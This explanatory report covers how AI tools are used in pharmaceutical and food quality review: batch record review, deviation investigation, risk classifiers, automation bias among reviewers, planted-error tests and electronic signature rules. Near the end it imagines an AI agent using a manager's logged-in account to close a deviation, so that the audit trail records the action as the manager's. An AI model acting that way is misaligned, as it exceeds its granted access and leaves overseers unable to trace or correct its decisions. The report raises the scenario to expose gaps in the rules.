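SAP sells a software feature that reads the documents attached to a release check and proposes results to the QP, who makes the final decision. According to SAP's *Analyze the documents attached to custom release checks*, "extensive search in the big documents is not needed anymore". A QP who skips that search relies on the tool to find everything relevant. The QP can check the tool's findings against the source pages it references, but those references don't reveal anything it missed.

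### Review by exception and real-time release

Drug makers relied on software for parts of product release long before language models existed. In review by exception, electronic batch record software compares each entry with a preset limit, and the reviewer focuses on the entries outside those limits. If 1,990 of 2,000 entries are normal, the reviewer focuses on the other ten.

The reviewer remains responsible for the other 1,990 entries. Before anyone relies on the list of exceptions, the company has to establish that the limits are right for the product, that the software catches every entry outside them, and that staff cannot bypass it. For each batch, the reviewer still has to confirm that the software used the correct version of the recipe and that every exception has an acceptable explanation. Reviewing only the exceptions saves a lot of reading, but a single mistake in the setup can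 affect every batch.

Kayla Britt, who runs a biocomputing consultancy, opens her Pharmaceutical Online article *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* with a scenario of this kind. An AI agent reviewing batch records by exception checks a result against the process limit in a document that is current and approved, but for the wrong strength of the product. The result is within that limit, so the agent does not flag the record, and the quality staff approve it. The same could happen in the drink plant if it also made a weaker powder that needed only 15 minutes of mixing. The 16-minute mix would meet that limit, and the manager would not be told about the mixer.

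Britt argues that writing "the agent missed it" in an investigation describes the failure without explaining it. Some errors, such as using the wrong document, are defects that someone can locate and correct. Others come from random variation in the model's output, and no single repair removes them. To tell the two apart, a company needs to have measured how often the system makes each type of error before putting it into use.

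A language model can also make it unclear what counts as an exception. Conventional software checks for conditions that somebody listed in advance, so a tester can try an example of each. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to flag "anything unusual", there is no such list, and when the chatbot flags nothing, either the record is clean or the chatbot missed a problem.

Real-time release testing replaces some laboratory tests on the finished product with measurements taken during production. Romero-Obon and colleagues mention models that use such measurements to predict how a medicine will dissolve. With a regulator's approval, a company can use these predictions instead of dissolving sample tablets from each batch. The company must first show that the predictions match laboratory results closely enough under all the conditions in which the plant will run.

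Annex 17 of the EU's GMP guide does not allow a company to rely on ordinary testing of the finished product instead when the real-time results fail, so the company cannot choose whichever result it prefers. It has to investigate the failure, and the QP has to consider the production record and any deviations as well as the predictions before certifying a batch.

Both methods produce results that someone can check. A reviewer can compare an entry with its limit, and a laboratory can dissolve real tablets to test a prediction. A one-page summary has no equivalent reference, because experienced reviewers would disagree about what belongs on it.

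### Similar deviations and their causes

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes what a drug maker does after discovering a deviation. Staff record it, classify its severity and contain the immediate problem. They look for the root cause, then propose, approve and carry out a corrective and preventive action (CAPA), check that it worked, and close the case. The person who investigates the deviation is not allowed to approve the CAPA.

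A root cause is the underlying reason for a problem, and investigators often look for it by asking "why" several times. In one example, a mixer stopped because its timer cut out. The timer cut out because moisture got into its housing, and moisture got in because a new cleaning procedure uses much more water. Replacing the timer would fix the mixer for only a few weeks, because the new procedure would let moisture in again.

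FUJIFILM Biotechnologies, which makes medicines for other companies, uses generative AI to search about two decades of records and suggest possible causes of manufacturing deviations. Its chief digital officer gave no error rate or measured time savings when he described the system at a conference, according to Health Data Management's *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (2026). The article points out that such a tool could rank events that merely look similar above one with a more relevant cause.

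Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav (2024), in *Can Foundational Large Language Models Assist with Conducting Pharmaceuticals Manufacturing Investigations?*, converted the descriptions in 20 real investigation reports from Merck into embeddings, long lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The closest pairs described similar events, but in one pair, where both reports concerned false rejects during particle inspection, the root causes were different. Many unrelated pairs also had similarity scores of around 0.9 out of 1, probably because all the reports came from the same industry and used similar language.

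The Merck researchers also asked three models to extract facts from the reports. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were mostly accurate, but each mistook a major contributing factor for the root cause in several cases. The researchers scored these answers as "acceptable" because better prompts could mostly fix them. In a live investigation, the same mistake could lead to the wrong repair. One report did not name the site of the deviation, and Claude 2 inferred the wrong site from other details. Current models would probably do much better, but extracting a cause from a finished report is easier than finding one that nobody has identified.

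Eli Lilly uses embeddings to look for trends in deviations. *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis* (Coyne, 2026) describes a system in which software groups deviations by the meaning of their descriptions instead of the category their authors chose. A language model then names each group, and staff decide whether it represents a real trend. Coyne calls the outputs "signals, not conclusions". She says experts confirmed that the groups matched real trends, but gives no figures.

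A pattern in old records can have several explanations. If seven of the nine earlier mixer stops happened at night, the night staff may be doing something wrong, or the plant may make its stickiest product at night and that product may overload the motor.

The records may also be wrong, since they contain what investigators concluded at the time. Mayer-Negm (2025), in *It's not the AI,… it's the way you use it*, interviewed six senior quality professionals at five drug companies. They described staff rushing investigations to meet deadlines and often attributing deviations to "human error". If six of the nine reports give operator error as the cause, a tool that relies on them will tend to suggest operator error again. If the manager accepts the suggestion, the tool will have a seventh such report to draw on the next time the mixer stops.

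Someone has to inspect the mixer in person to establish the cause. An engineer could run it with the suspect timer to see whether it cuts out early, fit a new timer and run it again, then look for evidence of a power cut or anything else that would explain the stop. Even a good explanation is provisional until the repaired mixer has run for some time without trouble.

Mayer-Negm's interviewees did not think language models were fit to determine a root cause or a CAPA by themselves. They saw more promise in using one as a devil's advocate. If everyone on the team already blames the night shift for the nine stops, they could ask the model for three other explanations. Wrong suggestions do little harm here as long as the team checks them before acting.

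Software can check the form of a CAPA much more easily than its content. Rombach and colleagues propose building the rules of the process into the software, so that an AI agent cannot skip a step or go ahead without a required approval. They acknowledge that this would not reveal whether a CAPA addresses the root cause. If a damp timer caused the problem, for example, "Retrain the operator" can have an owner, a deadline and a measurable result without fixing the timer.

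### The risk classifier at the packaging site

Staff classify a deviation early, and the class affects how much attention it receives later. Under the *EANM guideline on quality risk management for radiopharmaceuticals*, a deviation with medium or major impact may lead to rejection of the product and a thorough investigation, while a company may accept an isolated deviation of no concern. The guideline also gives a reason to consider minor deviations together. A reactor that heats up too slowly may eventually fail to reach the required temperature.

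The misleading classifier that the consultant Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026 was used at this early stage. The case is his own account of an unnamed European client. The tool processed the incident description, prompted the person reporting it to answer a few questions, and proposed a risk class and CAPA content. Because it had been trained on data from a sterile site, it rated every deviation at the packaging site low or medium, and the quality team approved each rating.

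A periodic review comparing a few months of ratings by site revealed the error. A closer look showed that the model's training data included nothing from the packaging site. The client then tightened its change control, the procedure for approving changes to systems. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site not covered by the training data.

An example with invented numbers helps explain why nobody noticed sooner. If 10% of a site's deviations deserve a high rating, a reviewer who sees five in a week has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of seeing none that do, so a week without a high rating is little evidence of a problem. Over 60 deviations, the chance falls to about 0.2% (0.9^60). But even a run that long might only mean that packaging carries fewer serious risks than sterile production, so somebody had to read the individual cases to find out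 whether the ratings were wrong.

Draft Annex 22 suggests that a person may need to review every output when a company has tested a model less. Bhandari's client already had people approving every classification. A monthly table of ratings by site would probably have been more useful than those approvals. *Protocol deviation outlier estimation combined with generative AI* describes a more sophisticated version for clinical trials, a statistical method for finding sites with unusual reporting patterns, which manual review often misses.

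Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, argue that language models can move from supporting decisions to making some of them, including in batch record review and parts of deviation handling. Draft Annex 22 would not allow this in critical uses. Bechmann and Albrechtsen propose controls that include input checks, searches of approved company documents, confidence thresholds and continued monitoring. They present no trial of the full set, so it is unclear how many wrong decisions would still get through.

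Several of these controls might have caught the packaging error. Bechmann and Albrechtsen would require an assessment before using a system at each new site. They would also compare new inputs with the data used in testing, which could have shown that the packaging reports were unfamiliar. They also suggest having a second language model check the first, but warn that the two may share weaknesses. Two models that had learned only from the sterile site might well have given the same low ratings. Their proposal to give a sample of cases to both the system and a human assessor would be a better check, provided the assessor rates each deviation before seeing the model's answer.

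## Why reviewers miss errors and how to test them

The quality team that approved every wrong risk rating from the packaging site behaved much as reviewers usually do. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. Researchers call this automation bias. They first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

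*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the tool didn't prompt them. The drink plant's manager would make a commission error by accepting "no impact on product" when the batch record shows a mixing time below the minimum. If the summary didn't mention the mixer and the manager never opened that page of the record, that would be an omission error.

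Checking takes attention, and when a tool is usually right, the effort seems wasted. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained automation bias by how people divide their attention and found that they skip their own checks most often under mental load. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The manager can check the mixing time on one page, but has to read all 150 pages to check that nothing else in the record matters.

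### Physicians given faulty advice

Most recent experiments come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

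NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot. Physicians who received sound suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed set.

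Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show how well the physicians would have done without it. Part of the gap between the groups may come from one group losing good advice on three cases, rather than from being misled. The trial does show that physicians can still be misled by AI advice after a 20-hour course.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each without help. The physicians then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the assistant's, but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

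Physicians gave up correct answers far more often when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the convincing sources at random, so the questions with such sources may have been harder. Still, a PCQI who finds that a cited paper on *Listeria* exists and seems to agree with the draft may stop checking too early.

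Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

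### Experiments closer to quality work

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with workers at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 product images as faultless or defective, making 9,600 inspections in all. Everyone saw an AI quality score between 0 and 100, and some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the software had located a possible defect. Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4% of the software's wrong calls, compared with 96.9% for those who also saw the heatmap.

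Workers with only the score found 82.0% of the defective products, but the software alone would have found 92.9%. The workers overruled some of its correct calls and accepted some of its wrong ones. Medical Economics describes a similar result in medicine, where adding a human checker lowered performance if the AI alone was better than people. It attributes this partly to distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts. A company that tests its reviewers therefore needs to count the good drafts they reject as well as the bad drafts they approve.

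The heatmaps also worked less well for 113 US radiologists looking for lung lesions. Radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate overall, but they overruled only 50.8% of the software's errors, compared with 57.7% for those who didn't see them. This may be because a missing component is obvious once someone looks at the right spot, while a faint shadow on an X-ray is still ambiguous. A link from a batch summary to the mixer's stop time would probably help in the same way as the factory heatmap. A link to the evidence that the powder is evenly mixed may help less, because the reader still has to interpret it.

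*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports a trial at a kitchen extractor hood factory that measured where inspectors looked. The time to check each unit fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the part 82% less often. The paper treats this as a lighter visual workload, which is reasonable, since most of the software's mistakes were false alarms. But the software was only about 85% accurate, and an operator who looks less often has fewer chances to notice a defect it missed.

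*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) found that testers looking for faults in video games became significantly less accurate when the AI described or judged an image wrongly. Detailed knowledge of the task partly offset this. When the AI described the image correctly but reached the wrong verdict, testers who had both the AI and this knowledge did best, with only 54.6% accuracy.

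The study most similar to a compliance review had a more encouraging result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt collection files against seven legal requirements. Students with an AI assistant that cited the relevant lines in each file were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement than those without one.

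Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with batch records, deviations or food safety plans. The general pattern probably carries over, because it appears among trained people in several kinds of work, but the percentages do not. The physicians worked on invented cases with no patient at risk, and half of the suggestions in the flawed set were wrong, far more than a plant would tolerate from a tool. A quality manager can also compare a summary with the original record, whereas a physician with a written case has no answer to look up. But the record is 150 pages long, and the manager has little reason to open it when the tool has been right for months.

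### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a tool for long enough may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

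Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, is cautious about the result. The researchers adjusted for several differences between the two groups of patients, but others may remain. They also did not report how long doctors spent looking, and differences in that time could explain some of the fall.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with an AI tool. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after it was removed, which was not a statistically significant difference. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool, but the trial found no lasting change in their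 unaided work.

The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors over a longer period, which makes it somewhat more convincing, though three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The evidence does not establish that quality staff will lose skill, though the worry is reasonable. Neither study covered people who had trained with AI from the start, as many future reviewers will have.

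### Why a better tool may help less than expected

The number of wrong drafts that get past review depends on three quantities:

errors reaching use = number of drafts × error rate × share of errors missed

In an invented example, a company's AI tool writes 1,000 deviation summaries a year, and 10% contain a serious error. If reviewers miss one error in five, 20 bad summaries get through. The company then buys a better tool that makes serious errors in 4% of summaries. How much this helps depends on how closely people still read them.

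| Situation | Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Share missed | Errors reaching use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Better tool, equally watchful reviewers | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Better tool, less watchful reviewers | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| Better tool, much less watchful reviewers | 40 | 50% | 20 |

In the last row, the company has cut the tool's errors by 60% and its product is no safer.

The share of errors that reviewers miss can rise even if they stay just as careful. Suppose 60 of the old tool's 100 errors were obvious, such as a missing batch number, and reviewers caught all of them. The other 40 were subtle, and reviewers missed half. If the better tool removes only the obvious errors, 20 errors will still reach use, but the share missed will rise from 20% to 50%.

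Actual results can be much better than this. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Twelve readings (10% of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all readings) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Diagnoses improved more often than they got worse.

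A plant can easily count its drafts and can estimate the tool's error rate by testing. The share of errors that reviewers miss is harder to measure, because missing an error leaves no sign. Staff may learn about it from a complaint months later, or never.

### The trade in draft Annex 22

Draft Annex 22 lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the decision, but under clause 3.3 of the copy that PIC/S published, the description of the model's intended use must then include the operator's responsibility. The company should also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process".

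Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of this work. The company may need to review or test every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well it has tested the model. A company can't save money on testing the software by assuming that a human reviewer will catch every error.

Sachin Bhandari, who described the packaging site's classifier in Pharmaceutical Online, considers monitoring the reviewer harder than monitoring the software. In his experience, most teams have had far more practice at testing software than at showing that people review consistently. Attendance at a course or a signature on every draft would not show that. Reviewers need a test like the one food plant staff use for a metal detector, which they check by passing a piece of metal of known size through it.

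Under clause 4.3, the acceptance criteria for a model must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If staff currently classify 92% of deviations correctly, a model that classifies 88% correctly fails. The company therefore has to know how accurate its staff are, and as Drapeau has pointed out, few companies do.

The court study shows one way to get such a figure. Worledge and colleagues took 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had already granted judgment, had three trained law students check each case independently, and treated the majority view as correct. Of these cases, 4% had defects that should have stopped the judgment entirely, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment. A drug maker could do the same with 200 closed deviations.

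Clause 4.3 sets a minimum standard that may be low. If human reviewers miss a third of the serious deviations, a model that also misses a third would satisfy the clause. The clause also applies only to the model, while the patient's safety depends on the model and the reviewer together. A company should test the combination as well, because the factory workers in Senoner's study did worse when given only a score than the software did by itself.

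Clause 9.2 suggests marking very uncertain predictions "undecided", which would leave those cases to a person. Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 deviations and gets 40 wrong. It marks 150 as undecided, including 30 of the 40 errors. The other ten errors are among the 850 confident predictions. Only about one in 85 of these is wrong, so a reviewer is likely to skim them. A plant that uses this option should still have somebody independently classify a sample of the confident cases.

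These clauses don't formally cover language models, but the draft says companies that use these models for non-critical work may consider the same principles where they apply.

### Qualifying a person for one tool and one task

Drapeau proposes a practical way to monitor reviewers. He objects to training programmes that treat "AI qualified" as a status a person gets by completing a course. In his scheme, a company qualifies a specific person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, against criteria set in advance. If any of these changes, the company must reassess the qualification.

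The drink plant's manager might qualify to review batch summaries from version 3 of a tool. That qualification wouldn't cover reviewing the tool's hazard analyses, which requires different knowledge. It also wouldn't automatically cover version 4, which might make different mistakes from the ones the manager had learned to look for.

Drapeau compares this to a media fill, a test that makers of sterile medicines use on their filling lines. Staff run the line as usual but fill the containers with a nutrient liquid in which bacteria would grow. This tests the room, the equipment and the staff at once. He has seen one fail because of how people worked, even though nothing was wrong with the equipment.

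He also lists four things a company could test: whether a reviewer can detect a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, output that goes beyond the tool's intended use, and, under realistic time pressure, a materially altered fact. He notes that "understands AI risk" is not testable.

Some evidence supports assessing people individually. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), professionals who score sleep recordings adopted between 10% and 78% of the AI's input, with a median of about 46%. At least one relied on it too much and accepted its false positives, which a group average would hide.

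The scheme could take a lot of work. A company with six reviewers, three tasks and a supplier that updates its model every quarter would need 72 reassessments a year (6 × 3 × 4). Drapeau limits the number by calling for reassessment after "material" updates, but a customer who can't see what the supplier changed will have trouble judging which ones are material. He presents no trial showing that reviewers qualified this way miss fewer errors, so the scheme is sensible but unproven.

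### A test with planted errors

The most direct way to estimate the share of errors a reviewer misses is to put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewer finds. At the drink plant, someone could copy old batch records and their AI summaries, then alter some of the summaries. One might omit the mixer's early stop, while others might give the minimum mixing time as 15 minutes instead of 20, name an uninspected timer as the cause, or cite a stability study that doesn't exist.

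If the reviewer finds every planted error, the result is still less reassuring than it looks. Someone who catches a proportion *p* of errors will catch all of *n* errors with probability *p*ⁿ, assuming that the errors are equally hard and independent. The lowest detection rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

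For 20 errors this gives 0.861. A reviewer who detects 86% of errors would still find all 20 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score supports only a detection rate of at least about 86% at 95% confidence.

| Planted errors, all found | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 20 | at least 86% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

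One miss makes a noticeable difference. Finding 19 out of 20 planted errors supports a detection rate of only about 78%. To show a 95% rate while allowing one miss, a company needs to plant 93 errors.

The result also applies only to the mixture of errors in the test. If the 20 errors include five of each of Drapeau's four kinds, a perfect score supports a detection rate of only 55% for fabricated references. To show 86% for each kind, the company would need 80 errors, 20 of each. Clause 5.2 of the draft annex similarly requires that models be tested with enough data in every subgroup for adequate statistical confidence.

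The test also needs summaries without errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything would find every error. With 20 altered summaries and 40 correct ones, the company can measure both missed errors and wrongly rejected summaries. But at the industry estimate of three hours per record for manual review, 60 records would take 180 hours. Most plants would have to use shorter extracts or spread the test over a year. Several reviewers could also share the work if the company accepts a team result instead of individual ones.

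Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. Mixing altered drafts into their normal workload avoids this, but nobody should alter a live record, since a false entry could lead to a wrong release. The company can instead alter copies of closed records and put those in the review queue, provided that whoever runs the test can clearly identify the copies and nobody can use them to release a real batch.

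The frequency of errors in the test also matters. If a third of the test drafts are wrong, reviewers soon expect errors, whereas the better tool in the earlier calculation gets one draft in 25 wrong. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read 500 drafts to see 20 errors. A small food manufacturer will never have that many drafts, so it should use planted errors to find weak spots rather than to measure a precise detection rate.

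### Measures that experiments have tested

**Warning signals.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each suggestion. The ratings came from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

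This is the best direct evidence for a remedy, although the true effect could be quite small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. When several models miss the same error, a wrong draft could get a green light, and that might make matters worse. Bechmann and Albrechtsen gave the same warning about using one language model to check another.

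The factory heatmaps and the court assistant's citations both support showing reviewers where to look. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Using AI to highlight the original text cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved quality. For the drink plant, this suggests that a tool that highlights the important passages in the batch record may be more useful than one that summarizes it in a page.

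Explanations are less dependable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Physicians in Chanda's study found citations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. A citation is useful if the reviewer opens the source and checks whether it settles the question for this product.

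**Judging before seeing the draft.** A reviewer who first writes down their own opinion can compare it with the tool's answer. A PCQI at the salad plant could list the hazards from the walnuts, the drain and the new pepper before opening the AI draft. Any hazard missing from the draft would then stand out. This is probably the best protection against omissions, because the reviewer's list doesn't depend on what the tool includes.

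There is little evidence that the order matters. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. Chanda's physicians all answered first, and some still gave up correct answers. But recording the first answers let Chanda's team count 110 corrections and 23 harmful changes, and a plant that keeps its reviewers' first opinions could make the same count.

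### Measures that rest mainly on advice

**Reviewing trends.** Bhandari's packaging site is a good reason to look at many decisions together, but it is one consultant's case. A company could track ratings by site and how often each reviewer changes a draft. If testing suggests that 4% of drafts contain a serious error, 500 drafts should contain about 20. If reviewers have corrected only two, either the tool is doing much better than it did in testing or they have missed most of its errors. Someone should then re-examine a sample of the drafts. As a precedent from medicine, Zhou's endoscopy unit monitors each doctor's detection rate and takes steps to improve the low ones.

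**Time allowed for each review.** Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on a case file that averages 55 pages, or roughly four seconds a page. The law students who audited the files took 14 minutes. The audit doesn't prove that haste caused the court's errors, but haste very likely played a part. No experiment gives a minimum time for reviewing a batch summary, but a company could time its reviewers during the planted-error test, then plan enough staff for them to work at the speed at which they passed. If a manager passes at 40 minutes per record and later approves ten in an hour, the test result is weak evidence that those approvals are reliable.

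**Practice without the tool.** A plant could have its reviewers handle one record in ten from start to finish without AI. No trial has shown that this preserves skill, and the Norwegian doctors seem to have kept theirs anyway. It would take up some of the time the tool saves, but the plant could use the results to update the unaided error rate required under clause 4.3. The plant would also still have people who can review a batch when the software is down.

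## Signatures and records

A test with planted errors measures how well a reviewer catches errors in general. When an inspector asks about a particular batch six months later, the company has to rely on the signed record it kept.

A signature ties a named person to a decision at a particular time. It should also show in what capacity the person signed. If an engineer and the quality manager both sign the drink plant's deviation report, the inspector needs to know that the engineer was confirming the mixing time and the manager was releasing the tubs.

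### The rules in force

The US rules on electronic signatures are in eCFR's *Part 11* (1997). Each signature must belong to one individual, and the company may not reassign it. The company must verify the individual's identity before assigning the signature, and must certify to the FDA that it intends its electronic signatures to be legally binding. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship".

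The company must also adopt and follow written policies that hold people "accountable and responsible for actions initiated under their electronic signatures". Under such a policy, a manager who released a batch because an AI summary looked fine is still responsible for the release.

Part 11 also requires an audit trail, a computer-generated log of when operators create, change or delete records. A change must not hide the earlier entry. If someone corrects the mixing time from 16 minutes to 20, an inspector must still be able to see the 16.

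Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA regulations require for drugs and dietary supplements. It exempts the records required by Part 117, the main US food safety rule, unless another law or regulation also requires them. If the drink powder is an ordinary food, Part 11 generally doesn't govern the plant's food safety records, even though the plant may well use the same quality software as a drug maker.

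The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is the EU equivalent of Part 11 for medicines. Under it, an electronic signature should have the same effect within the company as a handwritten one, stay permanently linked to its record, and include the time and date. The signature does not have to state its meaning, but companies should document the reason for changing or deleting GMP data, which Part 11 does not require.

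The annex sets its strictest requirements for batch release. A computer system that records batch certification should allow only Qualified Persons to certify, and should identify the person who did so by an electronic signature. An AI tool may prepare everything the Qualified Person needs, but the system should not allow the tool to certify the batch.

### What the 2025 drafts would change

In July 2025, regulators published revised drafts of Annex 11 and Chapter 4 (documentation) of the EU's GMP guide, along with a draft of Annex 22. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presents the three as one framework.

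The new version of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the rules for computer systems, is much more detailed than the old one. Anyone signing would have to log in again in full, although a password or biometric check would be enough for further signatures made in immediate succession. Where applicable, the system would prompt the signer for the meaning of the signature. If somebody later tried to change a signed record, the system would either block the change or show the record as unsigned.

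The audit trail would show who made each change, when, and the old and new values, and the system would prompt for a reason. Someone not involved in the work would review the trail, normally before the batch is released. The draft states that reading every entry may not be effective, and encourages companies to use software to help. A company could therefore use one AI tool to look for suspicious changes made by another.

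The draft has no equivalent of the 2011 clause that lets only QPs certify batches. EU law still reserves certification for the QP, but companies would have to infer that their software must enforce this from that law and the draft's general clauses on access rights.

PIC/S's *Chapter 4* deals more directly with AI and makes the company accountable for the integrity of any record that AI produces or processes. Under the chapter, the company should also name the people authorised to sign and make sure their qualifications fit what their signatures mean. Someone who knows only how to check a summary for spelling mistakes should not sign to approve a root cause.

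The chapter would also require a record, made at the time, of "what was decided and why", including what influenced the decision. If the drink plant's manager relied on the one-page summary, the summary would seem to belong in that record. But if a plant continuously monitors a validated process, the draft would let it limit its automatic batch reports to compliance summaries and exceptions. The person signing might then see less of the underlying evidence.

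The revisions to Chapter 4 and Annex 11 are not final. In April 2026, EMA's Brendan Cuddy told a conference that the review of comments on Chapter 4 was complete, but about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 still needed detailed review, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. GMP Publishing's *EMA*, a news item on the inspectors' work plan, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for both texts. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described them as works in progress. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until a new one replaces it.

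### Agents that use a person's account

Suppose the drink plant's manager logs in at 9:00, tells an AI agent to tidy up the open deviations, and goes to a meeting. At 9:40 the agent, using the manager's account, changes the mixer deviation from "open" to "closed", and the audit trail records the change as the manager's. Anyone who investigates later will look for the manager's reasons for closing the deviation, but the manager had none.

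If closing the deviation requires a signature, the company has probably broken Part 11 too. Signatures must be used "only by their genuine owners", and controls must ensure that any attempt by someone else to use one requires at least two people to collaborate. Saving the password in the agent's settings removes the need for that collaboration.

Part 11 defines an electronic signature as one that an individual has "executed, adopted, or authorized". This gives a little support to a company that might argue the agent is only a tool for signing, like a pen. But the signature must also be the equivalent of a handwritten one, which Part 11 defines as made with the "present intention to authenticate a writing". A manager sitting in a meeting has no such intention about a record they haven't seen.

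The new login that draft Annex 11 requires would stop an agent without the password from signing through a session the manager had left open. The agent could still make changes that need no signature, such as rewriting the description of what happened to the mixer. The draft treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only, and an agent that can edit records through the manager's account is very close to sharing it.

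Giving the agent its own account would fix the false name in the log. But the draft requires systems to log all "manual user interactions" and defines a user as an individual, so the requirement may not cover an agent's automatic edits. Draft Chapter 4 largely fills this gap by requiring records to identify "the individual or the system" that performed each task.

Limiting an agent to proposing changes works best if the agent also has its own account, because the log can then show which agent proposed a change, who started it and who accepted the result. Drapeau likewise argues that a person and a model can share work but not a signature.

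### What an approval click proves

The manager can also sign in person without reading anything. Opening the summary, clicking "approve" and typing a password might take 15 seconds. The signature would show the right name, time and meaning, and it would be good evidence that the manager agreed to release the batch, but it would not be evidence that the manager had looked at the mixing time.

Under Part 11, a signer needs only one of the two signature components, such as the password, after the first signature in a continuous session, so a reviewer could approve a queue of 30 drafts in a few minutes. At the packaging site described in Pharmaceutical Online, the list of approvals would have looked the same if the quality team had checked each risk rating carefully.

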